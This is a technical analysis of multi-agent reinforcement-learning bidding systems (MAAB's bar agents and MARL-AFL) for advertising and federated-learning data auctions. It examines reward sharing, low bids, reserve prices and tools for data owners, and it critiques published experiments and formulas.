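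Giving each bidder its own bar agent deals with the second problem. To deal with the first, Wen and colleagues added the rule that sets both rewards to zero, which they call the bar gate. They write on their conference poster that the gate is meant to avoid extremely high bars, since a bar agent that demands too much now loses its own reward as well.

### One auction, step by step

Both agents in a pair observe the same budget, value and time left. The bidding agent chooses a bid $b_i$ and the bar agent chooses a bar $\bar b_i$, and neither sees the other's choice. In the Alibaba simulation, both chose from the same 21 levels between 0 and 5.

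The auctioneer receives only the bids, picks the winner and announces the payment $p$. The training program then adds up what all the buyers won, $R$, and splits it among the bidding agents according to bid size, so that agent $i$ is due $\alpha_i R$. The bar gate $z_i$ is 1 if agent $i$'s bid is at least the bar and 0 otherwise.

The training rewards for the bidding agent and the bar agent are

$$r_i^{\text{train}} = z_i\,\alpha_i R, \qquad \bar r_i^{\text{train}} = z_i\,p .$$

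Tang and Yu use a strict gate, which also blocks a bid that exactly equals the bar.

Suppose two agents bid 3 and 1 at a temperature of 4, for an item worth 2 to the first. Their bar agents have chosen bars of 2.5 and 1.25.

| | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | 3 | 1 |
| Bar | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Auction result | Wins and pays 1 | Loses |
| Share of the reward before the gate | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 |
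| Bidding agent's training reward | 1.24 | 0 |
| Bar agent's training reward | 1 | 0 |

The bars did not change the auction itself. Buyer 2's agent lost its share of the reward because it bid too little, and buyer 1's agent did not receive that share.

The losing bid sets the price, so bars raise revenue only if they raise the losers' bids. They can do that only because the agents share the reward. An agent that trains on its own winnings gets nothing when it loses, whether or not it clears its bar. At a temperature of 0.5, buyer 2's agent would have been due only 0.04 in this example, so the gate could have taken away almost nothing.

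Each pair has two Q-networks, which learn from the same stored auctions but with different rewards. Their targets are

$$y_i = r_i^{\text{train}} + \gamma \max_{b'} Q_i(o_i',b'), \qquad \bar y_i = \bar r_i^{\text{train}} + \gamma \max_{\bar b'} \bar Q_i(o_i',\bar b'),$$

with both maxima computed from older copies of the networks. In Wen and colleagues' version, the whole procedure runs as follows.

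```
for each episode:
    for each auction in the episode:
        for each buyer i:
            observe the budget, the value and the time left
            choose bid_i from Q_i, or at random with probability epsilon
            choose bar_i from Qbar_i, or at random with probability epsilon
        submit the bids only
        receive the payment p and every buyer's winnings
        R = sum of all winnings
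        for each buyer i:
            share_i = exp(bid_i / tau) / sum over j of exp(bid_j / tau)
            gate_i  = 1 if bid_i >= bar_i, otherwise 0
            reward for bidding agent i = gate_i * share_i * R
            reward for bar agent i     = gate_i * p
    store the episode and draw a random batch of stored episodes
    update each Q_i once and each Qbar_i twice
    every 200 episodes, refresh the older copies of the networks
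```

Wen and colleagues update the bar networks twice per episode to speed up convergence, and they list faster convergence as a topic for future work.

The bar agents take part only in training. In real auctions, the bidding agents bid without them, so the bars can affect bids only through what the bidding agents have learned. A platform can therefore keep its auction rules, which a reserve price would change, but nothing in a real auction stops an agent from bidding low.

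### A higher bar earns the bar agent nothing

Wen and colleagues expect each pair of agents to settle where the bar equals the bid. If the bar is above the bid, neither agent earns anything, so the bar agent learns to lower the bar and the bidding agent learns to raise its bid. If the bar is below the bid, the bar agent tries higher bars to increase revenue and the bidding agent lowers its bid to save money, until the bar and the bid are equal again.

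The first half of this account is sound, but the second half has a gap. Neither paper works out what a bar agent gains from a higher bar, although the answer follows from the formulas. The bidding agent chooses its bid without seeing the bar, and the auctioneer never receives the bar. The bar therefore can't change the payment. It can't change the next observation either, because that depends on the budget, the next offer and the time left. Against a bidding agent whose way of bidding stays fixed, the true value of a bar is

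$$\bar Q_i(o,\bar b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p \cdot \mathbf{1}(b_i \ge \bar b)\,\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\bar b'}\bar Q_i(o',\bar b')\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(b_i \ge \bar b)$ is 1 if the bid clears the bar and 0 if it doesn't. The second term is the same for every bar. In the first term, a higher bar can only turn some of the ones into zeros, and the payment is never negative. The expected reward therefore never rises with the bar.

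Suppose a bidder bids 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the payment is 1 whenever the bid meets the minimum. Every bid meets a minimum of 1, so the agent that sets the minimum earns an average of 1 per auction. It earns an average of 2/3 with a minimum of 2 and 1/3 with a minimum of 3. A minimum of zero also earns 1, and no minimum earns more.

High minimum bids may train the bidding agent to bid more, which would increase later payments, but the agent that sets the minimum has no way to learn that its own choices caused the increase. Q-learning credits an action only with its immediate reward and with what follows from the observation it leads to. If the bidder raises its bids over thousands of episodes, payments go up for every minimum that the bids meet, including a minimum of zero.

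The same reasoning casts doubt on the objection that a single bar agent would set extremely high bars. If its reward were the payment with no gate, it would earn the same amount whatever bar it set, so it would have no particular reason to set an extremely high one. With the gate, it has a reason to keep its bar low and still no reason to raise it.

A different reward, which neither paper tries, would produce the tug-of-war that Wen and colleagues describe. If the bar agent received a reward equal to the bar whenever the bid met or exceeded it, bars of 1, 2 and 3 in the example would earn 1, 4/3 and 1, so the agent would do best with a bar of 2. Against a bidder that always bid 3, it would do best with a bar of 3.

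### What could still push bids up

Even bar agents that don't favor high bars could raise bids by accident. The share of choices that each agent makes at random falls linearly from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 timesteps of training, each of which represents a minute of auctions. A bidding agent that faces random bars does better with a high bid because it clears more of them. The table shows how often a bid would clear its bar at the start of training, and how often it would do so later even if the bar agent set a bar of zero whenever it wasn't choosing at random.

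| Bid | All bars random | 5% of bars random, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95.2% |
| 1 | 24% | 96.2% |
| 3 | 62% | 98.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

In the earlier example, raising buyer 2's bid from 1 to 2 would increase its share of the reward from 0.76 to 0.88. With the random bars of early training, the same increase would more than double its expected reward, from 0.18 to 0.38. The random phase is short compared with the 2 million to 3.5 million timesteps of training, but the replay buffer holds 5,000 episodes of 60 timesteps each, so the agents keep learning from those first auctions for some time afterward.

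The later effect is only a few percent, but it could still matter because a fully shared reward alone gives agents no reason to stop at one low level of bids rather than another.

Bars could also stay high because a bar agent earns almost the same from any bar at or below the bidder's usual bid. Take a bidder that usually bids 3, bids at random 5% of the time and always faces the same payment. A bar of zero earns the bar agent the full payment, a bar of 3 earns 97% of it, and a bar of 3.25 earns 2%. The agent will soon learn to avoid 3.25. But the difference between 97% and 100% is small enough for the noise in a neural network's estimates to hide it, so the bar could end up almost anywhere from 0 to 3.

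If the minimum bid is 2.5, a bid of 2 earns nothing, and the bidding agent learns not to bid that low. It can't see the minimum, so the safe response is to bid a little more than seems necessary. The agent that sets the minimum is safest keeping it well below the bid. The bid and the minimum would therefore probably settle some distance apart, rather than meet as Wen and colleagues predict.

Wen and colleagues plotted the learned minimum bids, or bars, for only one episode of the two-agent experiment. Both bars stayed below the bids throughout, and they rose and fell with the bids. Agent 1's bid and bar both peaked at timestep 19 and both reached a low at timestep 60. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that bar agents adjust to values and budgets. But bars chosen at random between zero and the usual bid would also be higher on average when that bid is higher, so the pattern doesn't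 show that the bar agents set the bars to raise revenue.

Neither paper tests any of these explanations. A simple test would replace the payment in the bar agent's reward with a constant. If revenue stayed just as high, the payment would have contributed nothing, and the bars would be working through chance and the bidders' caution. Another test would replace the bar agents with bars drawn at random from some range below the usual bid. Drawing random bars would take much less computation than training a second network for every buyer.

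### Simulations with and without bars

The best evidence that bars raise revenue comes from a comparison on the Alibaba data of four systems: the full system, a version without bar agents, and two versions with a fixed bar. Wen and colleagues gave the three groups of advertisers unequal budgets and trained every version for 2 million timesteps. They doubled the total budget from their main experiments to make the effect of the bars easier to see. All results come from test episodes with the bars removed. The table gives means and standard deviations.

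| Version | Social welfare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 104.0 ± 3.3 | 99.6 ± 18.2 |
| Fixed bar of 1 | 104.5 ± 1.4 | 114.3 ± 17.1 |
| Fixed bar of 4 | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 164.9 ± 1.3 |
| Learned bars | 103.9 ± 1.2 | 134.6 ± 8.2 |

Learned minimum bids raised revenue by 35% without a noticeable loss of welfare. The fixed minimum of 4 raised revenue by 66% but reduced welfare by about 4.5%. One likely reason is that a minimum of 4 leaves only five of the 21 bid levels, so the groups have little room to show which of them values an item more. High prices also use up budgets sooner.

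Revenue varied widely between runs without bars, as it had under a fully shared reward, but hardly varied with a fixed bar of 4. A high bar seems to determine the level of bids, which the shared reward alone does not.

The advantage of learned bars over fixed ones is less certain than their advantage over no bars. If each figure comes from three runs, as in the main experiments, the 35-point gain over no bars is about three times its standard error. The 20-point gain over the fixed bar of 1 is less than twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with so few runs.

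Wen and colleagues also tried only two fixed bars, near opposite ends of the range. If revenue and welfare change linearly between them, a fixed bar of about 2.2 would match the revenue of the learned bars and give welfare of about 102.4, compared with 103.9 for the learned bars. That difference is not much larger than the standard deviation of either result. Learned bars may therefore only save a platform the trouble of finding a good fixed bar. This would still be useful where the scale of bids differs between markets, but a platform can also search for a good fixed bar in simulation.

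### The full system offline and on Taobao

The main offline experiments compared four other bidding methods with MAAB, which used bars and a temperature of 4. The first method used the bids that advertisers had set by hand. In the second, each agent trained alone, assuming the others would keep their manual bids, but all the agents used what they had learned in the test. The third trained agents on individual rewards, and the fourth on a fully shared reward. Wen and colleagues ran each method three times, training the learning agents for 3.5 million timesteps.

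| Method | Welfare, equal budgets | Revenue, equal budgets | Welfare, unequal budgets | Revenue, unequal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual bids | 64.5 | 16.9 | 64.5 | 16.9 |
| Agents trained alone | 101.0 ± 2.5 | 68.3 ± 6.7 | 97.0 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 5.2 |
| Individual rewards | 104.1 ± 0.8 | 86.8 ± 1.2 | 99.6 ± 0.6 | 85.0 ± 2.9 |
| Fully shared reward | 104.3 ± 2.3 | 66.9 ± 10.2 | 103.0 ± 2.4 | 52.9 ± 12.4 |
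| MAAB | 105.3 ± 1.3 | 80.6 ± 3.2 | 103.4 ± 0.7 | 69.0 ± 3.6 |

MAAB had the highest welfare in both settings, though by small margins. It recovered about two thirds of the revenue lost to full sharing when budgets were equal, and half when they were unequal. Its revenue was still 7% and 19% lower, respectively, than with individual rewards.

When budgets were unequal, the first group had three times the money of the second. Under individual rewards, the first group won 35.3% of the value available to it and the second won 29.2%. Under MAAB, the first group won 31.3% and the second won 33.5%. Most of the gain in welfare thus came from the group with the least money, while the richest group did worse.

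The manual bids gave identical results in both settings, which suggests that they never came close to using up the budgets. They also brought in far less revenue than even the agents with a fully shared reward. A seller that had seen only manual bids would see its revenue rise sharply after switching to any of these agents, and might not notice that the agents were bidding less than competing ones would.

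These experiments don't isolate the effect of the bars, because MAAB also differs from both kinds of independent learner in its temperature. In the earlier temperature experiment, which had no bars, a temperature of 2 lowered revenue by 6% and raised welfare by 1.6% compared with individual rewards. MAAB lowered revenue by 19% and raised welfare by 3.8%. The comparison is loose because the training runs differed in length, but it suggests that a platform concerned mainly about revenue might do better by sharing less of the reward than by sharing more and adding bars.

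Wen and colleagues also tested MAAB live on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, from 30 January to 3 February 2021. The test used 1% of the traffic in Taobao's display advertising system and compared MAAB with agents trained on individual rewards. The networks received more information about each ad than in the simulations, and the system updated them every two hours. Wen and colleagues reported only relative results, to keep the actual amounts confidential. Compared with the individual-reward agents, MAAB's welfare was 4.6% higher and its revenue was 3.9% lower. Each of the three groups of advertisers won between 4% and 5% more.

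Real advertisers therefore got more for less money, and the platform earned about 4% less. The loss was smaller than in the offline experiments, but the published results include no measure of spread for the five days. The test also didn't include a run without bars, so it can't show whether the bars kept the loss small.

A later comparison from Alibaba, *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (Mou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), found a similar trade-off in a larger simulated market with 1,000 agents and 70,000 chances to show an ad. It tested several methods, using ten random seeds for each. MAAB's welfare was 3.3% higher than that of agents that each optimized their own bids as if their rivals' bids were fixed (4,880 against 4,723), but its revenue was 5.4% lower (4,855 against 5,130). Both differences are at least three times their standard errors. Again, the comparison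 covers MAAB as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bars.

Mou and colleagues criticize multi-agent methods of this kind as heuristics that are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Their own method sets no minimum bids. Each agent bids its value multiplied by a factor, and the method searches for the set of factors that gives the highest welfare while keeping every agent close to its best response to the others. For an agent that maximizes value within a budget, the best response is to raise its factor until it has spent its whole budget or reached the highest factor allowed. This requirement rules out agents that bid low and leave their budgets unspent, as they tend to do under a shared reward.

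A penalty setting controls how strictly the method enforces the equilibrium. At a middle setting, welfare was 5.5% higher and revenue 3.1% higher than with the separately optimized agents. At the loosest setting, welfare was 18% higher but revenue was 9% lower, a larger loss than MAAB's. So even this method avoided losing revenue only when it enforced the equilibrium fairly strictly.

### One party has to train every bidder

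MAAB's training program needs a record of everything the buyers win to calculate the total reward, and every bid to divide that reward among the agents. It also needs each buyer's budget and values, which make up the agents' observations. Alibaba has all this data because it runs both the auction and the bidding agents. It also receives the payments, so it has a reason to train the agents with minimum bids.

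A data marketplace may be in a very different position, because two drug companies bidding for the same hospital's records might not want to tell the marketplace or each other what those records are worth to them. If the buyers instead hired their own company to train the agents, that company would have a reason to keep the shared reward, which lowers prices, and leave out the bars. In Tang and Yu's version, the bars never reach the auctioneer, so an auctioneer that saw only the bids could not check whether a buyer had used a bar agent.

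A buyer can also bring its own agent. The bar gate works by withholding a reward during training, so it doesn't affect an agent trained without it. The auctioneer will accept that agent's bids however low they are, because the bars don't exist in the actual auction. A MAAB agent's bids could also fall again if the buyer lets it keep learning from a shared reward without bars.

Buyers may have good reason to leave MAAB. Mou and colleagues calculated how much an agent could gain by changing its own bidding factor while the others kept theirs. Under MAAB, the most any one agent could gain was 15.7% of what all 1,000 agents won together, only slightly less than the 16.6% for separately optimized agents. For example, an outside agent trained only on its own winnings could outbid MAAB agents that had learned to give way to buyers with higher values. This might raise prices, but it would undo some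 of the welfare gain that the shared reward is meant to produce.

Results from a market in which everyone uses the same system are also a poor guide to a mixed one. Yang and colleagues simulated 48 advertisers, half using a standard bidding algorithm and half using one of eight alternatives. On the version of their data with few purchases, the average value won by the standard half ranged from about 19 to 35, depending on which alternative the other half used. It was 16 when all 48 advertisers used the standard algorithm. MAAB was not among the alternatives, so it is unknown how its agents would fare against agents using other systems.

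When every buyer brings its own agent, there are no bars, but there is also no shared reward to cause the low bids that the bars were meant to counter. Separately trained agents can still settle on low bids, as Banchio and Skrzypacz found in first-price auctions. Bar agents cannot prevent this, because no one can withhold the bidders' rewards.

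## A test in federated-learning auctions

In 2023, Tang and Yu's MARL-AFL applied the shared reward and the bar agents from advertising to data auctions. In its simulated markets, buyers won more value than under any rival method, and owners earned about as much as under the best rival. But Tang and Yu did not run the system without bar agents, so their results can't show whether the bars kept bids up. Later work on bidding agents from the same research group has not tested this either.

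### What changed from advertising to data

MARL-AFL keeps MAAB's observations, payment rule, temperature of 4 and bar agents. Tang and Yu do not give the range of bids their agents could choose from, so it is unclear how strongly that temperature made them cooperate.

MARL-AFL's stricter bar gate, which also blocks the reward for a bid equal to the bar, makes little difference. If bids and bars come from the same list of amounts, as in MAAB, the lowest bid on the list can never earn a reward, but the second-lowest still can.

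The larger change is that buyers have to learn what they are bidding for. A buyer finds out what an owner's records add to its model only after training on them. Each MARL-AFL buyer therefore estimates the value in advance from a list of features $q^t$, such as the owner's identity and the amount of data:

$$v_i^t = \ln\!\left(1 + \Theta_i^{\top} q^t\right).$$

The weights $\Theta_i$ determine how much each feature counts. If the weighted features add up to 3, the estimate is 1.39. If they add up to 6, it is 1.95, so twice as much data is worth only about 40% more. After training on an owner's data, the buyer compares the actual value $y$ with its estimate and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error:

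$$\Theta_i \leftarrow \Theta_i - \eta\left[\ln(1+\Theta_i^{\top}q) - y\right]\frac{q}{1+\Theta_i^{\top}q},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The formula for the estimate covers one owner at a time and leaves out the data that the buyer already has. Two hospitals with nearly identical records would both count in full.

A buyer can make this correction only for owners whose auctions it has won. If it overestimates an owner's data, it will probably win and discover the mistake, but if it underestimates the data, it will probably lose and learn nothing. Buyers could therefore keep bidding too little for good data even without colluding, although experience with similar owners may correct part of the error.

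*A Bias-Free Revenue-Maximizing Bidding Strategy for Data Consumers* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced BR-FEDBIDDER, a bidding method that learns from lost auctions as well as won ones. Earlier methods learned only from auctions they had won. A buyer that bid 5 and lost knows that the price was at least 5, which helps it estimate how likely any bid is to win. Using the lost auctions improved the accuracy of the trained models by 1.2 percentage points on average. The paper did not report the effect on bids.

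Data also differs from an advertising slot because its owner can work for several buyers at once. Tang and Yu allow this as long as the owner's computers can handle the load, but their model doesn't include the load. Each auction has one winner, and the agents do not observe how many buyers the owner already serves.

Selling the same data repeatedly could lower prices. Suppose three buyers value an owner's data at 10, 4 and 2 and bid those amounts in a second-price auction. The first buyer wins and pays 4. If the owner then offers the data to the other two, the second buyer wins and pays 2. In a third sale, the last buyer has no rival and pays nothing unless there is a reserve price. If the first buyer expects a second sale, it can sit out the first auction, let the second buyer win, and then buy the data for 2 instead of 4. This would be another reason for low bids that doesn't involve collusion,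 and MARL-AFL's experiments don't cover it.

### Seven markets of five buyers

Tang and Yu used six standard image collections. Four contain handwritten digits, letters or Japanese characters, one contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs. They simulated 10,000 data owners with between 1,000 and 10,000 images each, and added noise to the images of half the owners.

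No public records of bidding in such markets existed, so the researchers simulated them. They set up four markets of 120 buyers, which used six existing bidding methods in varying proportions. In the four simple methods, a buyer bids a constant amount, a random amount, a random amount below its estimate of the value, or a fixed fraction of that estimate. The other two come from advertising and serve a single advertiser. Bidding Machine (BM) forecasts values and costs to maximize profit, and RLB uses reinforcement learning to win as many clicks as possible.

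The main test used seven separate markets with five buyers each. All the buyers in a market used the same method, so the MARL-AFL agents bid only against one another. The table gives welfare (the total value that buyers won) and revenue (the total they paid) for MARL-AFL and its two strongest rivals.

| Images | Welfare, BM | Welfare, RLB | Welfare, MARL-AFL | Revenue, BM | Revenue, RLB | Revenue, MARL-AFL |
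|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,001.0 | 1,056.1 | 1,094.7 | 893.7 | 865.1 | 903.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,092.5 | 1,035.6 | 1,204.2 | 885.2 | 724.7 | 857.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,086.3 | 946.2 | 1,300.4 | 797.4 | 807.5 | 855.8 |
| EMNIST-digits | 953.8 | 974.6 | 1,131.1 | 901.6 | 897.4 | 887.9 |
| EMNIST-letters | 996.3 | 1,035.1 | 1,245.2 | 851.7 | 858.9 | 901.6 |
| KMNIST | 1,168.7 | 1,257.2 | 1,295.2 | 804.6 | 842.7 | 873.8 |

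MARL-AFL's welfare was higher than the best rival's on all six collections, by an average of 12.2%. Its revenue was 1.9% higher on average, but 3.1% lower than BM's on CIFAR-10 and 1.5% lower on EMNIST-digits. Tang and Yu report no spread between runs. If we treat the six collections as six trials, the average welfare gain is almost four standard errors above zero, while the revenue gain is only a little over one. The buyers clearly did better, but the difference in owners' revenue could easily be due to chance.

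The buyers' models were also more accurate than with the best rival, by 2.8% when all owners had a similar mix of images and by 4.0% when the mix varied between owners. These are relative gains, equivalent to about 1.9 and 1.6 percentage points. Around half of the 4.0% gain comes from CIFAR-10 alone, where accuracy rose from 22.3% to 24.9%.

### What buyers paid for the value they won

Tang and Yu play down the two cases of lower revenue, arguing that revenue depends heavily on the auction mechanism. But all seven markets used the same mechanism, so it can't explain why their revenues differed. Revenue is also the more important of the two figures for data owners.

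Across the six collections, buyers paid 0.73 per unit of value under MARL-AFL, compared with 0.82 under BM and 0.79 under RLB. MARL-AFL's ratio was lower than BM's on every collection and lower than RLB's on three. In total, MARL-AFL's buyers won 972 more units of value than BM's and paid 146 more. If value and money are measured on the same scale, owners received about 15% of the extra value.

A lower price per unit of value doesn't necessarily mean that the agents bid less. Suppose an owner's data goes to a buyer that values it at 10 instead of one that values it at 8, while the second-highest bid stays at 6. The price per unit of value falls from 0.75 to 0.60, although the owner earns the same amount. Readers would need the bids to tell lower bidding from better matching of data to buyers, and Tang and Yu did not report them.

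### The missing comparisons

The results do show that prices didn't collapse. In Wen and colleagues' two-agent experiment, sharing the reward cut revenue by more than half, and nothing similar happened here. The bar agents may be the reason, but there are at least two other possible explanations. MARL-AFL shares the reward only partly, and in Wen and colleagues' Alibaba simulation, a little sharing without bars reduced revenue by only about 6%. The budgets may also have been so small that buyers spent nearly all of their money, in which case total payments would mainly reflect the budgets. Tang and Yu do not report the size of the budgets and leave tests with different budgets to future work.

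The most direct test of the bar agents would have been a run without them. Wen and colleagues had run such a test in advertising and found that learned bars raised revenue by 35%. Tang and Yu credit the bars with part of MARL-AFL's advantage over RLB, but the two systems differ in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one part.

They also didn't compare MARL-AFL with the same agents trained together on their own winnings, or with agents trained on a fully shared reward. RLB is a poor substitute for agents trained together on their own winnings because it was designed for a single buyer. Wen and colleagues found that, with equal budgets, MAAB brought in 18% more revenue than agents that had each trained alone, but 7% less than agents that had trained together on their own winnings. So although MARL-AFL brought in slightly more revenue than BM and RLB, it might still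 bring in less than agents that compete properly.

The rivals may have had a further handicap. *Multi-Session Budget Optimization for Forward Auction-based Federated Learning* (2023), a later paper from the same group, describes BM as taking its settings from past auctions and keeping them fixed in new ones. If those settings came from the simulated records, BM had learned to bid in mixed markets of 120 buyers and was then tested against four copies of itself.

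Tang and Yu also present MARL-AFL as fair to every buyer, but they report only totals. Unlike Wen and colleagues, they do not give separate results for richer and poorer buyers, so the published figures would not show if one of the five buyers had done badly.

### Later bidding agents

The group's later bidding agents each serve a single buyer. *Multi-Session Budget Optimization* introduces MultiBOS-AFL, for buyers that recruit owners gradually over many training sessions. It uses two deep Q-networks, one that sets how much of the budget to spend in each session and one that bids within the session. The bidding network receives the same kind of information as a MARL-AFL agent and the same kind of reward, which is the value of each owner it wins, with no deduction for the price. Tang and colleagues (2025) later published the method at a machine-learning conference under the same title.

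BR-FEDBIDDER has an unusual goal that could help owners. The "revenue" in its title is the buyer's return, not the payments to owners. The method tries to spend as much as possible while keeping the return per unit spent above a target $R$:

$$\max_b \;\text{total cost} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\text{total return}}{\text{total cost}} \ge R .$$

A buyer with this goal has reason to keep raising its bids as long as the return stays acceptable, whereas an agent under MAAB's shared reward loses nothing by leaving money unspent.

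The published results suggest that buyers in BR-FEDBIDDER's test market were limited mainly by their budgets. Dividing each buyer's reported return by its return per unit spent gives roughly what it spent. With a budget of 300, this estimate is close to 300 for nearly every method, including the simplest ones. So data owners received almost all the money that buyers had. Individual owners may still have received low bids, since buyers that pay less for each owner can recruit more of them before the money runs out.

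*A Reinforcement Learning-based Bidding Strategy for Data Consumers in Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang, Yu and Li, NeurIPS 2025) presents RLB-AFL, the most recent of these agents. RLB-AFL gives a deep Q-network information about past states of the market and groups similar states together, because the exact same state rarely occurs twice. Its average total utility was 10.56% higher than that of the best of eight rival methods. The abstract mentions neither joint training of several buyers nor collusion. Both would be worth studying with RLB-AFL because it uses past states, and some experiments with simpler agents found that memory let bidders sustain low prices.

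The table compares the tests of the three agents whose experiments are described in detail.

| System | Buyers in the test market | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| MARL-AFL | Five, all using the same method | Value won, payments, model accuracy |
| MultiBOS-AFL | Nine, each using a different method | Value won, amount of data won, model accuracy |
| BR-FEDBIDDER | Ten, each using a different method | Buyer's return, return per unit spent, model accuracy |

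Only MARL-AFL trains several learning buyers together, and none of the three tests measures collusion. The other two markets also contained more than one learning agent, because RLB was among the rivals. But MultiBOS-AFL treats its rivals as part of the environment, and BR-FEDBIDDER assumes a buyer's chance of winning depends only on its own bid. Neither test includes MARL-AFL as a rival, so we don't know how its agents would do against buyers that had not learned to cooperate.

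In their 2024 survey, Tang and colleagues list resistance to collusion, which they define as no subgroup being able to earn more by colluding, among the properties that an auction system should have. Yet none of the five experimental measures they describe as common in the field tests for it. One of them, the payment to owners, could at least reveal a fall in prices, but the tests of MultiBOS-AFL and BR-FEDBIDDER do not report that payment.

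Other recent work on data markets uses learning agents in different roles. In *An Auction-based Marketplace for Model Trading in Federated Learning* (2024), the marketplace uses reinforcement learning to decide which buyers receive which models. In *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2025), several agents learn at once, but they act for the workers who supply data. If those agents learned to coordinate, the likely danger would be high prices rather than low ones. *Privacy as Commodity* (March 2026) warns that data owners could coordinate their bids to inflate payments, and leaves the design of a market that resists this to future work.

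### Tools for data owners

A data owner can protect itself by refusing low bids instead of relying on the buyers' training. In *Stakeholder-oriented Decision Support for Auction-based Federated Learning*, a research plan from 2024, Tang names low bids as a possible source of losses for owners and proposes tools that would help them set a floor price and decide how much computing power to commit. The survey from the same year found only four earlier studies of decision tools for owners. All four concern reverse auctions, and each covers a single aspect of the owner's decisions.

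*Agent-Oriented Joint Decision Support for Data Owners in Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang, Yu and Li, 2024) describes the group's first such tool, PAS-AFL. It decides whether an owner should accept new training tasks, how many to pass on to other owners it trusts, and what price to ask. It also accounts for the owner's workload, which MARL-AFL leaves out. The number of unfinished tasks, $q$, grows when the owner accepts new work and shrinks when the owner completes tasks or passes them on.

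The asking price depends on the workload, the owner's reputation $r$, its willingness to take on work $\rho$ and its reserve price $p^{\min}$:

$$p = \max\left\{p^{\min},\; \frac{q}{2\rho r}\right\}.$$

The owner accepts new tasks only if $\rho\, p\, r > q$. A busy owner is supposed to ask for more, but the two rules together prevent it from ever selling above its reserve price. Whenever the second amount in the formula is larger, $\rho\, p\, r$ equals $q/2$, which is less than $q$, so the owner turns the work down.

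For example, an owner with a reserve price of 10, a willingness of 1 and a reputation of 0.5 asks for 10 and accepts new work when it has four unfinished tasks. With six, it still asks for 10 but refuses new work. With 12, it raises its price to 12 and also refuses.

The problem comes from the derivation. PAS-AFL assumes that demand for an owner's data rises in proportion to its price. The part of the objective that depends on the price is then proportional to

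$$p\,(\rho r p - q),$$

which is a parabola that opens upward. Tang and colleagues find the price at which the slope is zero and call it optimal, but on such a curve this is the lowest point. The published formula therefore gives the worst price, not the best one. With demand that rises with price, there is no best price at all, because the owner could always gain by asking for more.

In practice, this leaves the reserve price as the owner's only protection against low bids. PAS-AFL doesn't calculate that price, so the owner has to set one that covers its costs. That prevents a loss on each task, but it doesn't help an owner whose data is worth far more to buyers than it costs to provide.

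In simulations with 100 owners and six buyers, PAS-AFL still gave owners 28.77% higher utility on average than the best alternative. When Tang and colleagues replaced the pricing rule with simpler ones and kept the rest of the system, utility fell by only 1.6% to 6.3%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from managing the workload. The six buyers each followed a preset strategy and none used reinforcement learning, so the test can't show how learning buyers would respond to owners that refuse low bids, or whether they would settle on bids just above the reserve price.

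Owners can also leave for another marketplace. Tang and Yu, in *Reputation-aware Revenue Allocation for Auction-based Federated Learning*, a 2025 paper, model several marketplaces that compete for owners. Each marketplace keeps part of what buyers pay and passes on the rest. An owner counts itself satisfied if it earns at least as much as its past average across marketplaces. After $s$ satisfactory and $u$ unsatisfactory experiences, it gives the marketplace a reputation of

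$$\frac{s+1}{s+u+2}.$$

A marketplace whose data owners earn too little can lose both owners and buyers, because owners prefer marketplaces with a good reputation and buyers prefer those with many owners. The proposed method, ARAS-AFL, helps a marketplace decide how much of its revenue to share. In simulation, it attracted almost twice as many owners as the best alternative.

This gives a marketplace a reason to care about low bids, but ARAS-AFL changes only how the marketplace divides the money, not how much buyers offer. It would also be slow to reveal a fall in prices across all marketplaces. Owners that remembered higher payments would be dissatisfied at first, but equally so with every marketplace. Owners that joined later would have only low payments to compare with, and could be satisfied with them.

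## Price floors and supervisors run by the marketplace

A marketplace can refuse a low bid regardless of what software the buyer uses or how the buyer trained it. The simplest way is to set a reserve price. A reserve is useful against a bidding ring, a group of buyers that agree not to bid against each other, because it limits how little they can pay even though it doesn't make them compete.

### A reserve price against a ring

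Suppose two buyers compete in a second-price auction for one owner's data. Their values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each bids its value. Without a reserve price, the winner pays the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3.

With a reserve of $r$, both values fall short with probability $r^2$, and the data goes unsold. With probability $2r(1-r)$, only one buyer clears the reserve, and it pays $r$. With probability $(1-r)^2$, both clear it, and the winner pays the lower value, which now averages $r + (1-r)/3$. Average revenue is therefore

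$$2r(1-r)\,r + (1-r)^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{3}\right) = \frac13 + r^2 - \frac43\,r^3 .$$

The owner's expected revenue is highest at a reserve of 0.5, where it equals 5/12. The owner loses a quarter of its sales but earns 25% more than it would with no reserve.

If the buyers collude, only the one with the higher value bids. It pays the reserve whenever its value is high enough, which happens with probability $1-r^2$, so revenue is

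$$r\,(1-r^2).$$

Without a reserve, the owner gets nothing. With a reserve of $r$, revenue is $r-r^3$. The slope of this curve is $1-3r^2$, so revenue peaks at about 0.385 when the reserve is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577.

| Reserve | Revenue if buyers compete | Revenue if they collude | Auctions without a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.234 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 25% |
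| 0.577 | 0.410 | 0.385 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.328 | 56% |

The owner can set a reserve without knowing whether the buyers are colluding, because choosing 0.5 when 0.577 would have been better, or the reverse, costs it at most 0.01. But it needs to know roughly what the data is worth to buyers. If their values ran only from 0 to 0.5, a reserve of 0.577 would prevent every sale.

Buyers also lose when items go unsold, although these are the items they value least. At a reserve of $r$, the share of the total value lost is $r^3$, which is 12.5% at a reserve of 0.5 and 19% at 0.577.

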